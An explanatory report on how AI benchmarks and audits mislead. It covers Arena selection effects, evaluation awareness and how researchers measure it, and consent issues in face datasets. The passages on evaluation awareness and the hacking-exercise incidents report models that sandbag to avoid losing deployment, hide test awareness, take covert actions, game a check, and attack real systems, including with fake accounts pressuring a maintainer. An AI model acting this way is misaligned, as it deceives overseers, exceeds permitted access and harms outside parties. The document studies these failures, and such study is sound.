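A vendor can prepare its model for a benchmark without training on any of the test items. For example, it might train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions before testing it on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it can distort comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as malpractice, since practising a task is an ordinary way to get better at it.

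Newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether this was because developers had learned to use that power better. They gave every model the same additional training on task-related data before comparing them. Old and new models then followed the same relationship between computing power and accuracy, according to a summary from the researchers' institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The newer models' advantage had come from more earlier training on such data.

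The adjustment also changed the evidence for "emergence", the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. After the extra training, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller model sizes. The smaller models' earlier low scores were probably due more to a lack of practice with the questions than to a lack of knowledge.

The result covers only MMLU, so newer models may still be better at other work. The method also requires training each model, which outsiders cannot do for many commercial products.

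Chatbot Arena offers a more direct test of whether such practice carries over to other tasks. On this website, anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that companies advertise and the press follows. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small language model on equal amounts of data containing different shares of Arena conversations. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, which uses another AI model to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

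| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment is stronger evidence of a narrow improvement than the facial analysis audits, because the researchers controlled the training and measured both tasks. The model's win rate more than doubled, while its accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. However, this was a single experiment with one small model, and MMLU may be a poor measure of what else the model learned from the Arena conversations.

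LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. That correlation may weaken once a vendor trains for the test, as Goodhart's law predicts, so the size of the gain on the Arena is uncertain. Some gain is likely because prompts recur. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

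Vendors do not have equal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena ranking.

### Publishing the best of many versions

The Arena score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

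π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

The ranking converts these strengths into points. A model 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The score also depends partly on luck, because the number of votes is limited.

Vendors can test unreleased models on the Arena under code names and do not have to publish the results. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

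Suppose a vendor submits several versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the published margins of about ±20 imply. The vendor then publishes only the highest score.

| Versions tested | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

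With 27 versions, the vendor gains about 20 points without having built a better model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) derive the general formula in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. The expected excess is the standard deviation multiplied by the average maximum of one draw per version from a standard bell curve, which is 2.0 for 27 draws. The expected gain on an independent later test is zero. They also cite the Athanor project, whose researchers reran their best candidates and found that for 19 of 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

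Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. But a vendor that can discard the lower score benefits from such random differences.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The example above also suggests that luck alone adds 10 or 20 points, not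 100. A larger gain would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them.

Real versions of a model often differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of another Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, although their margins of error still overlap slightly. LMArena argues that helping vendors find their best model is good, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. If the winner collects as many new votes as it had at first, and the ranking pools them all, a 20-point excess due to luck falls to 10. But new votes from the same sort of users would not correct for a version that suits Arena voters better than it suits customers.

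LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any vendor may submit as many versions as capacity allows. It says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. After the criticism, it promised that if a vendor had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The fresh votes would reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck.

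### The Llama 4 version that voters saw

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which a different version of the model had earned. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena called that version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also said it would add the released version to the ranking, and it published more than 2,000 of the contests that voters had judged. According to The Decoder (2025), the Arena version tended to give longer answers in these contests, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

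Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch text, which Willison also reproduced, credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and the entry's name on the Arena included the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta responded at the time that it experimented with many variants, and LMArena then changed its rules.

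The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

The votes for the Arena version were real and may have measured that version fairly well, but a developer who chose the released model because of the Arena score would have relied on a test of a different version.

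### Gains that shrink on a separate test

The same problem arises inside laboratories when a system uses test scores to improve itself. Such a system proposes changes to its own instructions, tools or training, and keeps the ones that raise its score on a set of development tasks. By October 2026, Chen and colleagues had reviewed 114 studies of such systems. In 24 of them, the researchers reported that gains on the development tasks carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test.

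One loop, the Mendel Gödel Machine, rewrote the software that lets a language model work as a programmer. The system's accuracy on 60 development tasks rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, but its accuracy on two held-out benchmarks rose only 10.0 and 13.3 points. Benchmarks can differ in how much room they leave for improvement, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the gain was specific to the development tasks. The system had clearly improved, but the 42.4-point gain would badly mislead a reader who used it to predict improvement on other tasks.

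A robotics loop failed more completely. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, even though the changes the loop accepted had passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The test counted a reach as successful if the robot came within a spherical boundary, and the system learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

Chen and colleagues warn that 24 out of 114 is not a failure rate. Most of the studies did not report development and test scores in a way that would show whether they diverged, so the real number could be higher. Six of the 24 cases, however, concern a comparison system or a discarded candidate rather than the method the study proposed. The review also relied partly on an AI assistant to classify the studies, and when people checked its work, they found many more errors than an independent human reader made.

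### Best-case and consistent performance

Even an uncontaminated score can be misleading about how well a model works in everyday use, because most benchmarks measure how often a model gets a question right in one attempt or in the best of several. Someone who relies on a model daily also needs to know whether it will succeed every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts.

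Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter measure is still useful because it shows larger differences between models. The five best ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency but were only two percentage points apart on single answers. The wider range is more relevant for an automated process with many steps.

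Kelly and colleagues blame the remaining failures on benchmarks that reward a model's best performance. Their results are compatible with this, but they did not compare models trained under different kinds of test. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. Some of the failures may therefore come from technical limits that developers have tried to overcome, rather than because developers neglected a quality that benchmarks do not test. The team also chose prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use.

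### When an inflated score still ranks correctly

Many people use a benchmark to choose between models and do not need its exact percentages. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, using new pictures. Models scored lower on the new set, but their ranking stayed largely the same, even after years of public competition on the original. The new pictures may have been slightly harder, so the lower scores do not prove that developers had tuned their models to the old ones. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

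A benchmark ranks two models correctly as long as the real difference between them is larger than any extra inflation of the weaker one's score. Suppose model A would get 70% on fresh material and model B 60%. If tuning adds 12 points to A's score and 15 to B's, they score 82% and 75%, and A still leads. But if B would get 68% on fresh material, the same tuning raises its score to 83%, above A's. An inflated benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but rank the top models in the wrong order, where companies advertise differences of a point or two.

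If all models' scores were inflated equally, their ranking would not change, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice instead of trying to remove the practice each had already had. On the Arena, inflation is unlikely to be equal when one vendor has tested 27 private versions and another has tested one. Vendors that receive more of the users' prompts also have more material to train on. Limiting how often vendors can see their scores would reduce some of this advantage.

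The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task and only 20% of the time on another. If the leaderboard's operators retire D before users move from the first task to the second, D's rank stays too low for the new tasks. Even if every vote was honest, a buyer whose work resembles the second task would then choose the wrong model.

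Progress on new problems shows that benchmark gains have not come only from tuning. Kelly and colleagues point to a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and to AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Models could not have memorised a solution to that problem, because none had been published. These results come from the strongest systems working on selected problems, so they do not show which of two commercial models will handle a customer's routine tasks better, but they are hard to explain unless the models' underlying abilities have grown.

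## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

The products in the Gender Shades audit received one portrait at a time and returned a label, with no information about who had sent the picture or why. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, read long instructions and documents, and often write out their reasoning before they act. Details such as an invented company name in the instructions or a password left in an unlikely place may lead such a model to infer that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether the inference is right or wrong.

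Volkswagen's cars also recognised their test, but engineers had programmed them to. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Therefore, even if a vendor gives an auditor the same version and settings that customers use, the auditor could still see behaviour that customers don't.

### Considering, believing and acting

An audit result becomes misleading only if a model's conclusion that it is in a test changes what the model does. A model can also consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or conclude that it is in a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

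Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes for real and 1% of those it takes for tests. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. Auditors would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.4% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%), but the rate in real use would be 4.6% (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%). The audit understates the problem by

(share of tests recognised − share of real tasks mistaken for tests) × (misbehaviour when unaware − misbehaviour when aware)

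which is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 percentage points. If the model behaved the same either way, the second bracket would be zero, and even perfect recognition would leave the result intact. A rate of awareness therefore can't show how far an audit is off unless someone also measures the effect on behaviour.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only these disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths, even though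 the model had become better at recognising tests.

A detection rate also needs a false alarm rate, because a model that called everything a test would identify 100% of evaluations. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 10% of ordinary conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 80 tests and wrongly flag 9,990 ordinary conversations, so more than 99% of the conversations it flagged would be ordinary. A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found in September 2026 that a model often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

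Instead of prompting the model, researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses whatever the model doesn't write down. In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". The number of remarks can also change for reasons other than a change in awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

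In the third method, researchers study the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. They can compare the activations for prompts that look like tests with those for prompts that look like real use, find a pattern that separates the two, and watch for it while the model works. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also suppresses such patterns to see how behaviour changes. Most outside auditors could not use this method because they have only black-box access.

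These methods count different things, as figures for three Claude models show.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified evaluations | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed awareness of being evaluated | 2.3% |
| Mythos Preview | Internal signs of considering a test | about 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

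In Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. The shares for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

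The 96% comes from AISI's own testing. In 96% of runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure would include runs in which the model decided that the task was real. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives the share of tests in which the model firmly believed it was being tested.

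### The effect on behaviour

Concern about Claude models grew with Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model, meaning the one that behaved most as its makers wanted, and also reported that it was far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested. Its good results could therefore have come from better intentions or from better recognition of tests.

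Anthropic tried to isolate the effect of test awareness by suppressing the internal patterns linked to it and running the tests again. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often. In a later model, suppression reduced remarks about testing but hardly changed behaviour. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse under suppression, and Opus 4.7 showed a larger rise in deception than earlier models had. Suppression may disturb other processing, so some of these changes could be side effects. Even so, the results suggest that awareness had improved some models' scores, and that its effect in one model does not reliably predict its effect in the next.

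In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. According to the Longterm Wiki, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while the rate of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, rose from 2.3% to 4.5%.

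Stated awareness is too rare to explain most of that improvement. If both pairs of figures describe the same tests, runs in which the trained model showed awareness could account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. The rest must come from better behaviour or from awareness that the measurement missed.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert behaviour became more common when the team removed the model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than the training result, because training also changed other things about the model.

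Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and the evaluation group METR in its reasoning, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model still took covert actions, and it deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. Recognising the test could have made it look less capable than it was.

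Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning may also miss much of the effect. A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, covered 32,000 runs of six models. Prompt wording that suggested a test or real use predicted changes in how often models refused requests more reliably than their stated awareness did. The study was correlational and refusing is only one kind of behaviour, but the result is consistent with Opus 4.6 recognising many more tests than it mentioned.

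cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure counts cases in which awareness shaped a choice, but it doesn't show how the choice changed. Awareness might have led the model to refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise have accepted, or to take a risk because nothing seemed to be at stake, and these two changes would bias an audit in opposite directions.

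Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour when a model might be behaving well only because it recognises the test. UK AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none, but UK AISI asks readers to treat these results cautiously, partly because models' evaluation awareness is increasing. Opus 4.7's result is good news if the model would behave the same way in real use, but the result alone cannot establish that. Apollo Research (2026) says more capable models will probably be better at concealing their awareness, so the problem may become harder to detect as it grows.

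### Training against known tests

Models' training data includes benchmarks, as well as papers, forum posts and code that describe well-known safety tests. A model can learn from these descriptions what a test looks like, much as it can learn a benchmark's answers through contamination. Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, which shows that it had learned who ran such tests, but not whether its training data included those particular scenarios.

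Developers may also train a model on scenarios that resemble a test it has failed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Suppose the model is rewarded for leaving alone a password it isn't authorised to use. It could learn to respect access limits everywhere, or it could learn to recognise passwords planted as a test and leave only those alone. Both would earn the same score in training and on similar tests, but a model that had learned the second might still misuse a real password.

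Awareness appears to grow during training. Hobbhahn puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that in the study with OpenAI, awareness rose over a short training run even though the researchers had removed examples that showed evaluation awareness from one stage of the training data. Anthropic reported a similar result for Opus 4.5, which ended at about the same level as Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure.

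This makes it unlikely that models merely copy remarks about testing from their training examples, but it does not show that practice on known tests is the cause. The Longterm Wiki describes a study of 15 open-weight models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which awareness of being tested rose steadily with size. Larger models are better at all kinds of inference, including noticing that a situation is artificial.

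There is also some evidence that training teaches the intended behaviour. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training, which rewards behaviour its developers want, reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. A general improvement would produce this result, but so could learning to behave well only when the model recognises a test, because it might have recognised this one too. No published experiment here cleanly separates the two explanations. That would require comparing the same model's behaviour before and after the training in situations it took to be real.

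### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during "capture the flag" hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

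One contractor, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It missed a fourth incident in that review, so it later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulated internet |
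| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its practice machine shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and took passwords | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on the models' own statements. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

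The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. Its reasoning treated the outputs as simulated in 72% of actions and did not address whether the system was real in 27%.

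This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the separate copies directly, whereas nobody had asked the original. The original also had a legitimate reason for doubt because its prompt ruled out internet access, and the copies hadn't seen that prompt.

But the prompt cannot explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and was close to zero when the model published, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

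Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. An auditor who measured only the model's stated belief would have expected a large change in behaviour.

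A plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the plan in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started.

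The model's answers also varied with who was supposed to read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when promised a private note. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, readings of its activations suggested doubt that it didn't express. Anthropic treats those readings as weak evidence because the tool that turns activations into sentences can make things up.

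The internal research model checked more carefully, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It labeled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labeled 66% of the same evidence as real. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Yet when new instructions let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Some of the recklessness recorded in a test may therefore result from giving the model no way to stop.

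Opus 4.7's mistake had little to do with simulation. The belief that mattered was that it had permission, which a tester looking only for evaluation awareness would have missed. When asked during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. Evidence that the company had existed for years did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful note in the instructions cut it to zero.

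AISI had an incident of its own from 25 to 28 July. AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in this case. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

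AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent problems. The team advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

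That advice is sound for tests in which a model has to decide whether its target is real. It would go too far in an exercise that explicitly authorised an attack on practice machines, because the tester asked for that attack. In these incidents, the models failed by going beyond the permitted targets on weak evidence.

### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A lower rate in a simulation could mean better judgement or a better sense of what testers want to see.

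Replays of the real incidents provide some independent evidence of improvement. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Mythos 5 declined to continue in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. In the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined at the decisive point. Each replay covered a single turn, and the models were continuing another model's work, so the results may not show how they would behave over a whole task.

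XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models' better behaviour came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's held-out results suggest that training explains at least part of the improvement. They don't show how much, because the company has not measured how the same models behave when they firmly believe that a comparable situation is real.

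Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and had no permitted solution. The company has since added such scenarios to its standard tests. This should catch the same failure sooner, but future models could recognise the scenarios as a known test. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

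## Personal data collected in order to audit

To show that a product fails a group of people, an auditor needs data about people labeled as members of that group. Collecting this data can expose the people the audit is supposed to help, and the risk is greatest for small groups.

Suppose a product is wrong about 5% of a group, and an auditor wants to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. The auditor needs about 460 people from the group, almost regardless of the group's size. If the group makes up 1% of a collection of 100,000 people, a random sample would need about 46,000 people to include that many. Taking 460 people from each group requires far fewer people overall, but this balanced test includes 46% of the small group and less than 0.5% of everyone else.

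### The celebrities in CelebSET

The CelebSET benchmark, which exposed the wide age gaps in Microsoft's and Amazon's products, has this problem. Raji and colleagues took its pictures from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which white people far outnumber Black people.

| Group | Images in the source | Images in CelebSET | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29,613 | 800 | 2.7% |
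| White | 338,896 | 800 | 0.24% |

Raji and colleagues' counts imply that an image from the Black group was about 11 times as likely to end up in the benchmark as one from the white group, although they write that it was twice as likely. The ratio would be lower for people than for images, because the source also has fewer pictures of each person from underrepresented groups.

A test of the same size with the same racial makeup as the source would have had about 114 images of Black people. If half of them showed women, one mistake would have moved the score for darker-skinned women by almost 2 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points in CelebSET. The balanced design therefore made the audit much more precise for the worst-served group, but it also used more of that group's pictures.

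None of the 80 celebrities had agreed to be in a face recognition benchmark. Raji and colleagues considered asking them but thought they were effectively unreachable. Letting people opt out would have been easier to organise, but many would never learn that they were included. Each withdrawal would also remove 5% of a group's images, making later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

Withdrawal would have had limited effect, because the team published the pictures and labels with the paper, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. An audit through a public API also sends every picture to the vendor. Using celebrities reduces some of these risks, since their photographs were already public, but testing only celebrities would reveal little about how a product treats everyone else. Legal restrictions on publishing children's pictures also limited CelebSET, whose youngest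 subject was 14.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

A vendor that wants to repair a failure usually needs much more data than the auditor who found it. CelebSET has 1,600 images, while IBM said it had used half a million to train the gender classifier it released in 2018. An auditor can delete a private test set when the work is done, but deleting training photographs does not remove their influence from a finished model. Raji and colleagues mention a startup's deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, from sources including street cameras and a national face database. Such collection may make a product more accurate for Africans, but the people who supply the data have no say in it.

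After Gender Shades, IBM built a collection of photographs called Diversity in Faces to help researchers reduce bias. The photographs came from Flickr and carried Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture. The photographer grants the licence, so the person pictured may not know about it. IBM added measurements of facial features and offered the collection to researchers, including those at other companies.

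In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which generally requires companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. A judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The parties later agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst.

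Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in October 2022. According to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022), both had downloaded the collection to see whether it could improve their products, but neither adopted it. The court found that the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois, so the state's law did not apply. It also rejected the claim that the companies had unfairly profited from the pictures. This was because they had not used the collection to train or improve their face recognition, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

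Google's case lasted longer. In 2024 a judge ruled that the allegations, even if true, would not show a violation in Illinois, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database* reports. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Google got only part of it dismissed. They then settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

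None of the five cases ended with a ruling on whether a company may measure strangers' faces without consent in order to reduce bias. The rulings for Microsoft and Amazon offer little protection to a company that uses a collection of such measurements to fix its systems, because part of the two companies' defence was that they had not done so.

### The photographs in US government tests

Government tests raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In a 2019 article for *Slate*, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont used public documents and records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to trace the sources of the images in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. The people pictured included visa applicants, travellers boarding aircraft, people under arrest, dead people and sexually exploited children, as Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include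 images of vulnerable individuals* summarises. None of them had consented. In one collection of arrest photographs, 47.5% of the pictures showed Black people, who made up 12.6% of the US population.

NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own purposes and that it used the data under rules protecting human subjects. It said the images for child exploitation investigations had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security, which had used NIST's programme to test algorithms for that work. This reply partly answers the concern about who held the pictures, but does not show that anyone had agreed to their use. The case for testing software that might help find abused children is strong, and asking the victims for permission may be impossible or harmful. The argument is much weaker for visa applicants, whom an agency could at least inform.

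The collection of arrest photographs is the Multiple Encounter Dataset, which the FBI supplied. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)* (Curry, Founds and colleagues, 2009) describes its first version, which has 712 face images of 380 dead people and is open to anyone interested in biometric research. The team removed names and the circumstances of arrest but kept each person's date of birth, race, sex and weight. Some have visible bruises or bandages. A relative could easily recognise the people in the photographs, and a date of birth together with a face could help a stranger identify them.

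An older collection shows how little control there can be over a test set once it is released. In Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* (2023), the journalist Jon Keegan examined 3,248 police photographs of 1,573 people that NIST had distributed for decades. He found that 175 of the people had been minors, including two 12-year-olds. He reports that NIST then paused distribution and told recipients to delete the minors' pictures. NIST said the FBI had confirmed that everyone in the collection was dead but that, to NIST's knowledge, nobody had told their families. One study that cited the collection tried to infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher later retracted it because the researchers had not sought ethical approval.

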